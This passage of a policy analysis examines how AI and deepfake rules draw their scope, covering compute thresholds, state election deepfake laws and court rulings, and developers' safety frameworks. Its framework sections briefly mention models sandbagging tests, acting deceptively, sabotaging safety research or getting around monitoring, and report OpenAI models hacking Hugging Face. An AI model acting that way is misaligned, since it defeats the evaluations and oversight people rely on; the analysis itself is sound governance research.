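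Developers could still make particular decisions to avoid a legal threshold. Better evidence of this would come from their own training plans and from the itemized accounts that Casper and colleagues recommend. If a company planned a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, cut it to 0.98 × 10^26 after a law passed and gave no technical reason, that would be much stronger evidence of avoidance than a small model with high test scores. Researchers could also check whether models bunch below round numbers with no legal significance, such as 10^24. If they do, rounding in the estimates is the likely cause.

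### The case for keeping compute as a first filter

A weak proxy can still be useful if regulators use it only to choose which models to examine more closely. Epoch AI argues that a compute threshold needs to do no more than this, and that the most capable new models will probably continue to come from the developers who spend the most on computing. Developers also know roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, while test results come later.

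It is worse for a filter to miss a dangerous model, which nobody outside the company may then examine, than to catch a harmless one, whose developer then has to run unnecessary tests. This favors a fairly low threshold with light initial duties, plus a power to add models that fall below it, like the one the Commission has under the AI Act.

A developer that uses less compute to stay below a threshold usually gives up some ability, and its competitors may not. That loss shrinks as methods improve, which is why Casper and colleagues want regulators to review both the thresholds and the rules for counting compute as often as every three or six months. Epoch AI also suggests regulating developers as organizations, which would make the count for any single model less important.

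### Orders and bans that name a product

The narrowest scope condition names a specific model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the government's actions that summer as a licensing system in practice. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

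An order against two named models leaves customers free to use the same company's older models or a competitor's. Switching is easy for many of them, because a programmer can often change models by editing a line or two of code. A good deal of ordinary work probably moved within days, but public figures on where it went are lacking. If the government was concerned about an ability that only those two models had, the switching may have done no harm.

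The withdrawal is unusually well suited to a before-and-after study because its start and end dates are known. Services that pass customers' requests to many companies' models could compare daily use in early June, during the 19 days without the two models, and in July. If use of rival models rose on June 12 and fell on July 1, the order would be the likely cause. A rise that continued through July would be harder to interpret, because customers might have stayed with a new supplier or the whole market might have grown.

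Bans on DeepSeek's chatbot app also left its models available in other ways. In February 2025, Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app until late April over privacy concerns. South Koreans who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. DeepSeek had also released the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone with suitable hardware could run a copy. Microsoft and other US companies soon offered R1 on their own servers.

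DeepSeek had released the weights for download before these bans, so any rule that covered only the app left a gap from the start. Some people may have switched to the weights because of a ban, but a count of downloads could not show this on its own, because interest in R1 was rising rapidly around the world at the time. To show switching, downloads in South Korea would need to rise faster than in a similar country without a suspension, and then slow down after the app returned.

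Whether such a switch would be harmful depends on the purpose of the ban. If the aim is to keep personal data from reaching China, a person who moves from the app to a copy of R1 on a US company's server serves that aim. In the harm calculation, k is then close to zero, and even a high displacement ratio would be a good outcome. If the worry is that the model gives censored answers or writes insecure code, moving it to another server does not address the problem, and k is close to 1.

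## Statutes and court rulings: election deepfake laws limited to advertisements

Some US states have election laws much like the hypothetical one that required labels only on paid political advertisements. Other states' laws cover deceptive posts by anyone. These broader laws leave campaigns fewer loopholes, but federal courts have blocked some of them for restricting too much speech.

### What the state laws cover

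By July 2026, 31 states had enacted laws on AI-generated election content, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. The total includes California and Hawaii, where courts have blocked some of these laws. Most of the 31 states allow a deepfake if it carries a label, but a few, including Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, ban deceptive ones outright.

California's AB 2355, one of the narrower laws, requires political committees to label their AI-made advertisements with the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. A supporter who makes a similar video and posts it without payment does not have to label it.

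| Law | Content | Whose conduct | Races | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2355 | Advertisements | Political committees | Elections in California | No fixed period |
| Texas (2019) | Video, paid or unpaid | Anyone who intends to deceive or to harm a candidate | State races only | 30 days before the vote |
| Minnesota (2023) | Realistic video, images and sound, paid or unpaid | Anyone who intends to harm a candidate or influence the result | Federal, state and local | 90 days before an election or party convention, and once absentee voting starts |
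| Hawaii Act 191 (blocked) | Any communication for or against a candidate or ballot question | Anyone reckless about the effect, with exceptions for broadcasters and platforms | Elections in Hawaii | February of an election year until the general election |
| California AB 2839 (blocked) | Deceptive audio and visual media, paid or unpaid | Anyone, with lighter rules for candidates, broadcasters and websites | Elections in California | 120 days before the vote and up to 60 days after |

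Texas was the first state to pass a law on election deepfakes. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* reports that the law excludes federal contests, including the 2026 US Senate race, which dominated political advertising in the state and featured several AI-generated advertisements. The law also does not cover sound recordings, such as a cloned voice on the radio. Both legislative chambers passed versions of a reform in the last session, but none became law.

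The Senate advertisements fall into a gap that has existed since Texas left federal races out of its 2019 deepfake law. Candidates don't run for the Senate to avoid a state deepfake law, so these advertisements are not evidence that the law shifted deepfakes from state races to federal ones.

The 30-day limit is more likely to cause displacement, because a campaign can release a video on the 31st day before the vote at almost no extra cost. Criminologists who checked for displacement were also most likely to find it when they looked for crime moving to another time. A daily count of AI-made political videos could show whether releases cluster just before the restricted period begins. Campaigns may have other reasons to advertise early, so researchers would need to compare Texas with a state that has a different restricted period.

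A law limited to "advertisements" can still cover unpaid messages. Goldberg (2025), in *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details*, placed Hawaii's law among the narrower state laws because it applied only to political advertisements. But Hawaii defined an advertisement as almost any communication, paid or unpaid, that identifies a candidate or ballot question and takes a side. The state's lawyers later conceded in court that the law could apply to a private message seen by one person.

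### Federal regulators and broadcast advertisements

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, declined in 2024 to write new rules on AI-made advertisements. It said its existing ban on misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, the commission has authority over candidates and their agents but not over political action committees, foreign governments or private firms that run fake accounts from abroad.

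In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed requiring television and radio stations, along with cable and satellite operators, to ask whether each political advertisement contained AI-generated content. If it did, they would have to disclose this on air and in their public files. The proposal would not have banned any advertisement.

Brendan Carr, a commissioner who voted against the proposal, objected that an advertisement would carry a disclosure on broadcast television but not on a streaming service or social media. He argued that this would confuse voters. Someone used to seeing disclosures on television might, for example, assume that an online advertisement without one was authentic. The FEC's chairman also opposed the proposal, which he thought intruded on his agency's authority.

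Carr became chairman of the FCC in January 2025, and the proposal stalled. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (June 2026) noted that federal law still did not regulate such advertisements.

The FCC's rule would not have covered online advertisements, so the gap Carr pointed to would have existed from the start. The rule might also have led some campaigns to move money from television to the internet, but this shift would have been hard to measure because campaigns were already spending more online as audiences moved there.

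### Did AI-made content move to unpaid posts?

None of the evidence behind these laws shows that advertisement-only rules moved content to unpaid posts. In court, California and Hawaii relied on research on how deepfakes affect voters' trust and behavior, not counts of where campaigns published them. MultiState and WashU Law track statutes, not videos.

The best-known unpaid example came before California's labelling rule, AB 2355, took effect in January 2025. On July 26, 2024, the political commentator Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated voice imitated Kamala Harris, then vice president and a presidential candidate. Elon Musk shared it on X without saying that it was a parody. Users reposted the video more than 240,000 times, according to Colloton (2026) in *Kohls v. Ellison*. The video is an example of an original gap because the rule was not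 yet in force and Kohls was not a campaign that had stopped buying advertisements.

Foreign influence operations also relied on unpaid posts, but not because of labelling laws. They use accounts that pose as ordinary people, so they have little use for advertisements that name a sponsor. The Regulatory Review describes a Russian-backed network of AI-generated personas that posed as ordinary Americans on X until the US Department of Justice disrupted it in July 2024. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe personas that study their targets and adapt their messages to them.

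Researchers could look for displacement among campaigns by counting AI-made advertisements and posts in California and a similar state, before and after January 2025. However, Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* notes that most social media platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, have their own disclosure rules for political advertisements, so campaigns in the second state would face disclosure rules too. If those rules had already led campaigns across the country to switch to unpaid posts, comparing the two states would miss the change. Television advertisements would allow a cleaner comparison because the platforms' rules do not apply to them.

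A larger natural experiment began in the EU when new rules on the transparency and targeting of political advertising took full effect on October 10, 2025. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU around that time, citing legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. Politicians could still post on the companies' platforms without paying.

A study of this change should count unpaid posts instead of calculating their share of all political content. Suppose, using invented figures, that a party published 100 AI-made advertisements and 40 unpaid AI-made posts a month before the withdrawal, and only the 40 unpaid posts a month afterwards. The unpaid share would rise from 29% to 100% even though the number of unpaid posts had not changed. If the withdrawal had shifted activity to unpaid posts, they would have increased more in the EU than in, say, the UK or Switzerland.

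The EU rules were not specifically about AI, so the result would be evidence about political advertising in general. It could still help predict what campaigns do when a rule makes paid messages harder to use. Researchers would need to account for the rapid improvement in AI video generators over the same period. Spending may also have shifted to newspapers, television or smaller websites, which would not show up in a count of posts on Facebook and YouTube.

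### How the First Amendment limits wider laws

A state could close the gap by covering both paid and unpaid content, as California did with AB 2839. That law banned deceptive AI-made media about candidates, election officials and voting equipment. Kohls and other satirists challenged it under the First Amendment.

US courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict political speech because of its content, which means the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest. California's examples included robocalls that appeared to come from President Biden and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary.

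The law failed the second part of the test. Mendez found that people could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement, and that California had not shown why fact-checking and public education would be inadequate. The law also applied to media that were only "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects. It let almost anyone who received such media sue, whereas defamation law generally limits lawsuits to the people whose reputations suffered.

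The court also found the law too vague. A fake video in which a candidate promises openborders might lose the candidate votes in one district and win them in another, so its maker could not know in advance whether it would count as harmful. At the hearing, California's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris parody.

AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a label. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The required lettering was so large that it could fill the whole screen in many videos.

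California's exemptions also weakened its case. Candidates could post deceptive media about themselves with a label, and broadcasters and websites also faced lighter rules. The court applied strict scrutiny partly because the law treated speakers differently. California then asked the court to keep the labelling duty for satire without the rule on letter size. Mendez refused, partly because the duty would have applied to jokes but not to more harmful media made to deceive voters.

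A state therefore cannot protect such a law from being struck down just by applying it to fewer people. The court objected both to the broad range of harm the law covered and to narrow provisions that singled out certain speakers. Most of its suggestions for a lawful version would tie the law more closely to harm, for example by limiting it to false statements about when, where or how to vote.

### Hawaii's law on "advertisements"

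Hawaii lost a similar case on January 30, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) permanently barred the state from enforcing Act 191. As in California, the court agreed that the state had a compelling interest but found that less restrictive measures were available. The state's own expert said that people with better media skills were more likely to recognize a political deepfake, though he cautioned that teaching those skills would take more resources than a ban.

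Several provisions made the law broader than its focus on advertisements suggests. It covered media made with "digital technology", a term it did not define, so even a minor edit to a photograph might have counted. It applied for about nine months of every election year. A person could break it without harming anyone, because the offense was to disregard a risk of damaging a candidate or changing how people voted.

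Hawaii defended the law by arguing that an advertisement had to be a plain appeal to vote for or against someone. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii refused to read that limit into the statute because the statute's definition was clear. Drafters who want "advertisement" to mean a paid message therefore need to write that into the law.

Limiting Hawaii's law to paid content would have addressed the court's concern about private messages but left other problems. The law exempted media that carried a disclaimer, which the court treated as compelled speech. The court cited an earlier ruling that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech, which includes political advertisements. Neither the Hawaii nor the California ruling decided whether the short label AB 2355 requires from committees would survive strict scrutiny.

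Another state law had a setback in court in September 2026, when Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking a new election deepfake law. Hansen reported the ruling in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. MultiState's count of 31 states predates it.

### Why California's platform law failed

California's AB 2655 failed for a different reason. It would have required social media platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported near elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). X and the video site Rumble sued under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post.

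In its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Section 230 overrides the state law. The court did not need to decide the companies' free-speech claims. X has since defended the ruling on appeal in a brief published by the law firm Cahill.

Careful wording can solve some free-speech problems, but it cannot stop federal law from overriding a state law. According to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025), the judge said no part of AB 2655 could be saved. Congress has more freedom because it can create exceptions to its own laws. In the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it required platforms to remove sexual deepfakes.

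California's AB 2839 order protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement of that law, and its AB 2655 order protects only X and Rumble. Other satirists and platforms could still face enforcement in theory, although they would have a strong precedent to rely on.

If Section 230 prevents states from making platforms remove deepfakes, states have to pursue the people who make and share them. This is easier when a registered committee has bought an advertisement than when thousands of people repost a video. Section 230 therefore gives states a practical reason, separate from the First Amendment, to limit laws to committees.

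### Minnesota's law is still in force

Minnesota bans people from spreading deepfakes without the depicted person's consent if they intend to harm a candidate or influence an election. The ban applies only if the deepfake is realistic enough to fool a reasonable person and whoever spreads it knows, or has reason to know, that it is a deepfake. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted the Harris video, challenged the law in September 2024.

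A federal appeals court ruled against Kohls and Franson on February 9, 2026, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. It held that Kohls could not sue because he had labelled his videos as parody, so they were not deepfakes under the statute. Franson, who had voted for the law in 2023, could sue because her post carried no such label. But the court held that the lower court could deny her an emergency order because she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for one.

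The ruling means that a video can fall outside the law when its author posts it but arguably be covered when someone else shares it. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents Kohls and Franson, disputes this reading, arguing that coverage depends only on how realistic a video is and that the statute makes no exception for an accompanying label. The word "parody" was in the title of the Harris video but not in the video itself.

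If courts keep to this reading, someone who wanted to deceive voters could avoid the law by labeling a video as parody and counting on other people to share it without the label. Those people might be breaking the law, but prosecutors could hardly pursue thousands of them. An author who planned this might still be liable, since a court could doubt that the label was sincere. The lower court found that, as far as the record showed, Kohls had only ever posted constitutionally protected parody, so his case is not evidence of this tactic.

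X has challenged the Minnesota law separately. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains that a judge first put X's constitutional claims on hold and let its Section 230 claim proceed. In December 2025 she ruled that X could not pursue the Section 230 claim either, because it had not shown that it was likely to break the law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her finding that X is "agnostic about a user's motivation for disseminating the deepfake". The law's intent requirement therefore made it harder for a platform to challenge.

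X then amended its case. In September 2026 Minnesota's attorney general asked the court to dismiss the case, again arguing that X faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The appeals court had meanwhile refused to rehear Kohls and Franson's appeal. Their case is on hold for possible coordination with X's, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

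### The free-speech case for narrow definitions

Opponents of broad deepfake laws argue that political speech deserves the strongest protection, even when it is false. The US Supreme Court has refused to remove protection from false speech in general, although the government can punish particular kinds, such as fraud and defamation. Opponents consider it dangerous to let an official punish misleading posts about a candidate, because the official may belong to the candidate's party or be the candidate.

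The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii pointed out that candidates will not sue over a deepfake that helps them. A law that formally covers both praise and criticism would therefore mostly punish criticism.

Satire needs particular protection because it often works by resembling the real thing. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that joined both the California and Hawaii cases, has published invented headlines that readers mistook for news. A law that applies whenever a reasonable person might be fooled puts the most convincing parody at the greatest risk, and labeling the parody to protect its author spoils the effect.

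People may also censor themselves before anyone prosecutes them. Dawn O'Brien, the other plaintiff in Hawaii, wanted to post AI-made pictures of Governor Josh Green holding signs, one of which read "Satire and parody require labels". She said she would not post them while the law applied, because she was unwilling to add a disclaimer or risk a penalty.

A 2024 amendment to Minnesota's election deepfake law removes candidates convicted under it from office and bars them from future appointments. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute argues that removal would overturn the choice of the voters who elected them.

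Some supporters of deepfake laws also want them to be narrow. Goldberg calculated that AB 2839's period, which runs from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it, could cover nearly a whole year once special elections and primaries were included. He recommended 60 days before the vote, which would leave time to bring a lawsuit. The shorter period would protect more speech but let campaigns publish deceptive videos more than 60 days before the vote without breaking the law.

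### What a rule for advertisements misses

The main objection to limiting a disclosure duty to advertisements is that it leaves out the content that spreads most widely. For example, no campaign paid to distribute the Harris video, yet users reposted it hundreds of thousands of times, mostly beyond the control of the person who had labelled it. Evidence in the Minnesota case indicated that a governor and a US senator had found the video realistic.

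To compare paid and unpaid deepfakes, researchers would need to know how many people saw each kind, whether they thought it was real and whether it affected their vote. One famous video is not enough evidence that unpaid deepfakes generally reach more voters. Its repost count also doesn't measure how many viewers believed it, and many probably recognized the joke.

Hawaii's expert argued that deepfakes spread too quickly and stay in people's minds too firmly for corrections to work. The plaintiffs' expert replied that the same is true of written falsehoods, and cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced the spread of misinformation. Despite the conflicting evidence, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that targeted replies to deepfakes were a workable alternative because they would serve the state's purpose without restricting too much speech.

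The New Hampshire robocalls, which told people not to vote and were not satire, are a stronger example for critics of narrow laws. Texas's law would not cover such a call because it applies only to video. AB 2355 would require a label only if a political committee was responsible for the call, and a committee willing to impersonate a president would probably not add one. A law against using false messages to keep people from voting could cover the calls without restricting satire about candidates.

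Fake videos that merely make a candidate look bad are harder to deal with. If nobody pays to distribute one, a law limited to advertisements does not apply, and the candidate may have to rely on defamation law. Some deepfake laws let candidates seek an order to take a video down, but Goldberg points out that they usually have to ask before the two sides have exchanged evidence. If they wait until they have a stronger case, the election may be over.

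## Document analysis: what triggers AI developers' own safety frameworks

An AI developer's safety framework is its published policy on which tests and safeguards apply to which of its models, and when. Like a statute, it has scope conditions. These determine which models count as new or "frontier" (among the most capable), what counts as deployment, and which abilities trigger extra safeguards. A model outside these conditions may get less testing even if it could do as much harm as a model inside them.

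A company that writes its own rule can also keep its activity the same and change what the rule covers, whereas a company under a statute cannot change the statute's scope.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, says company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so vague wording in a company's framework can make its legal duty vague too.

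### Where three developers draw the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | All publicly released models, plus internal ones that Anthropic judges significantly riskier than those it has already reported on | Frontier models planned for release, major new agents, and updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains | New models with abilities near or above those of Google's other models, and later versions with material gains |
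| What counts as deployment? | Public release and internal use | External release, and internal use of significant agents | Any release outside Google, though a few trusted testers may get a model before the full assessment; internal use only if high-risk |
| Which abilities bring in safeguards? | Helping to make known or novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage in high-stakes settings; automating research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Critical" levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks |

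All three companies decide for themselves whether a model meets these tests. Google DeepMind compares a model with Google's other models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. A small model that beats last year's best could fall below it, although Google may run a quick check on such models. OpenAI gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term, and a group of its own leaders settles unclear cases. Anthropic also relies on its own judgment for internal models, but under its policy a model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies.

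The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Anthropic has somewhat more outside accountability because it commissions an external review about once a year of its compliance with its policy's procedures.

The frameworks also leave gaps in the harms they cover. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies. OpenAI's framework also focuses on harms that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

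Anthropic has changed the commitments in its safety framework. According to GovAI, its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to take alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

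OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. None of this is displacement, because the rule changes but the activity does not shift to another form.

### Models that never leave the company

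Many developers use models they have not released. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why these models may need more oversight than public ones. Customers, journalists and outside researchers do not see these models or what developers let them do. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs.

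Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how regulators deal with internal use:

- Unclear scope: a rule may leave it uncertain whether internal use counts, or where exempt research ends and everyday use begins.
- Fixed checkpoints: most rules assume a finished product, but a company can retrain an internal model or give it new tools every day.
- Missing information: a regulator may need documents to find out whether a company is covered, but have no power to demand them until it knows.

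They trace these gaps through four sets of rules.

| Rules | Does internal use count? | What does the regulator receive? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, because "putting into service" includes a company's own use | A general description of the company's process and reports of serious incidents; detailed reports once a model is on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but some duties depend on using a model "extensively", which the law does not define | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days |
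| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | Quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers every two years |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | Partly: developers must hand over material on request, but the bill's ban applies only to release outside the company | Code, data and model weights, if the regulator knows whom to ask |

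The EU position is less settled than the table suggests. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model "on the market". An explanatory passage says that building a model into a system and putting that system into service counts as placing the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act therefore covers most internal models in regular use, but say that regulators would not get the detailed reports. A regulator could cite the same passage to argue that those reports are required.

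In California and New York, developers write their own criteria for when a changed model requires new disclosures. If a developer assesses a model in January and then retrains it slightly every day, no single change may meet the criteria, yet by March the model may be much more capable. The next quarterly summary might mention the increase in capability, but it would not include the test data.

Kwon and Casper warn that gaps like these could encourage developers to keep their strongest models in-house, but their evidence is legal text, not a count of models. Developers already have a competitive reason to use unreleased models for research, so at least some of this activity is probably an original gap rather than displacement. To test for displacement, researchers would need to know when each model entered internal use, which developers rarely publish, and when the public got access. If the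 delay between those dates grew after a law took effect, and grew more at covered developers than at others, the law would be a plausible cause.

Internal use can also reveal dangers before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. A framework that applied only from public release would not have covered this use.

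Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but the month after the incident it called for the law to go further. One expert told the magazine that a stricter law might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

### Three disputed releases

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it usually reports a model's safety tests. It said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI published its current framework a day after the release, so that framework cannot show whether the company kept its earlier commitments.

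However, OpenAI's reply would be hard to refute under the current framework. It covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, and OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments", but the framework defines neither term. It also has a more useful general test, which is whether a release has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. A short note with GPT-4.1's test scores could have helped outsiders judge whether it met that test.

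Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its safety documentation weeks later, explaining that the first release was "experimental". Google DeepMind's current framework, which is a year newer, does not exempt a model just for being experimental. It treats any release outside Google as an external deployment and lets Google skip the full assessment only for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

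The framework requires Google to assess a model before release but does not require it to publish the results by then, so Google could test a model on time, publish late and still comply. The missing document left a gap in public information, but it was not evidence that Google had skipped the tests.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026, depended on the wording of one safeguard. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

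The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires at the High level. Fortune (2026) describes these safeguards as measures to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

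In OpenAI's framework, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in a table column that explains the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. For a model with High cyber ability, that column requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". A second table requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model with High ability in any tracked category. But the table lists this report as the response to long-range autonomy, so the requirement could apply to every High model or only to those with that ability.

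The Midas Project therefore has the better reading of the safeguards column on autonomy. But the duty in that column applies to large-scale internal use, not public release, so proving a breach would require evidence that OpenAI's staff had used the model on that scale without the safeguards.

OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to get around monitoring. But GPT-5.3-Codex may not have been such a model. OpenAI's system card describes it as suited to "long-running tasks" and reports "proficiency in autonomous operations" in cybersecurity tests, though neither description is equivalent to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy.

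The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards of this kind. In the same table, a model with High ability in AI self-improvement needs only stronger security controls.

The framework texts reveal gaps but not why a company used them. A developer may call a model "experimental" to delay paperwork or because it is unfinished, and an ambiguous table may be deliberate or badly drafted. As with compute thresholds, dated internal records would be better evidence. They could show, for example, that a company canceled a full assessment after relabeling the release.

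### Which promises are legally binding?

Under SB 53, these arguments about wording have legal consequences. Large developers must comply with the framework they publish under the law and, according to Fortune, may not make misleading statements about their compliance. California's attorney general enforces the law by seeking civil penalties, according to a State Assembly analysis of the bill.

A company can also have a second, voluntary framework. Since May 2026, OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its SB 53 framework. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal models, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework covers significant internal agents more generally. Anthropic likewise calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

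The legal document is broader in other ways. It includes harmful manipulation, and its definition of severe harm starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it would probably not violate SB 53 unless it also misled people about its compliance. An allegation like the Midas Project's would now have to start with the other document.

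A law that makes companies keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less, or to put more ambitious promises in a voluntary document. The companies give other reasons for having two documents. OpenAI says that some of its practices go beyond legal requirements, and Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the most serious risks. Comparing each company's documents before and after SB 53 took effect would help test those explanations. Commitments that moved from a binding document to a voluntary one would be evidence of avoidance, though companies also revise these policies for technical reasons.

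### Triggers that might hold up better

Measured ability is a stronger trigger than a label such as "frontier" or "experimental", because renaming a model does not change what it can do. All three developers tie safeguards to ability to some extent. Google DeepMind also runs quick checks on new versions of a model after further training and does a full assessment if it finds a large enough gain in ability.

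This approach takes testing time, and the results can mislead. A model may deliberately do worse on a test than it would in real use, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". Even strong results may leave doubt. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, yet the company could not be certain that the model had High ability. OpenAI treated it as covered anyway. Doing this in doubtful cases makes it less likely that a dangerous model will go without safeguards, but also restricts some harmless models.

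Tests at set intervals do not depend on a release date. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It used to test its models every three months and acknowledges finishing one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work.

Under Anthropic's present schedule, a model that staff start using just after one report's cutoff could go unreported for about seven months. A report can describe models as they stood 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after that publication. To shorten this delay, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, but the 30 days start only once Anthropic makes that determination. OpenAI has committed under EU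 rules to consider updating reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

None of the three frameworks requires equal safeguards across every access route. Google DeepMind, for example, requires safeguards against misuse for external releases but not for internal use, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for its own staff. Equal safeguards would prevent a gap like Grok's, where the private app stayed more permissive than the public account, but they could also block legitimate work, such as safety research that needs a model without refusals.

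A more practical rule would let safeguards vary with the risk of each route but require a new assessment whenever a company opens another route. OpenAI's framework does something similar when the company lets customers fine-tune a model or releases its weights, if the change makes earlier reports out of date. OpenAI also has a uniform safeguard for one risk. It says it monitors every use of its Astra model as an agent, including during training and testing.

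Covering internal use directly would close the largest gap. Of the three developers, Anthropic has the most explicit rules for reporting on internal models. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has drafted a sample framework that goes further. It covers any frontier model a company develops, sells or merely uses, and includes separate risk reports on internal use.

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. These triggers are closely tied to risk, but a regulator would depend on the company's account of how it uses the model. A threshold based on the total computation used to run the model would be easier to verify, but it would cover heavy, harmless use and miss a dangerous model that staff used sparingly.

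Either approach would take staff time and could expose trade secrets. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle confidential information, and California receives developers' quarterly summaries in confidence. SB 53 gives the state no independent way to verify those summaries. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring developers to submit the underlying test data as well, which would help only if the state also hired people who could interpret it.

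## How drafters can anticipate substitution

A drafter who wants to limit substitution has to decide how much of a rule's test to settle in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats this partly as a question of how much work each choice requires. Rules typically take more work to write, because someone has to decide the right answer beforehand. Standards tend to take more work to use, because people have to determine what the standard requires before they act, and a court may have to do so again afterwards.

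In a simple version of this comparison, a rule is cheaper overall when

n > (Dᵣ − Dₛ) ÷ (aₛ − aᵣ)

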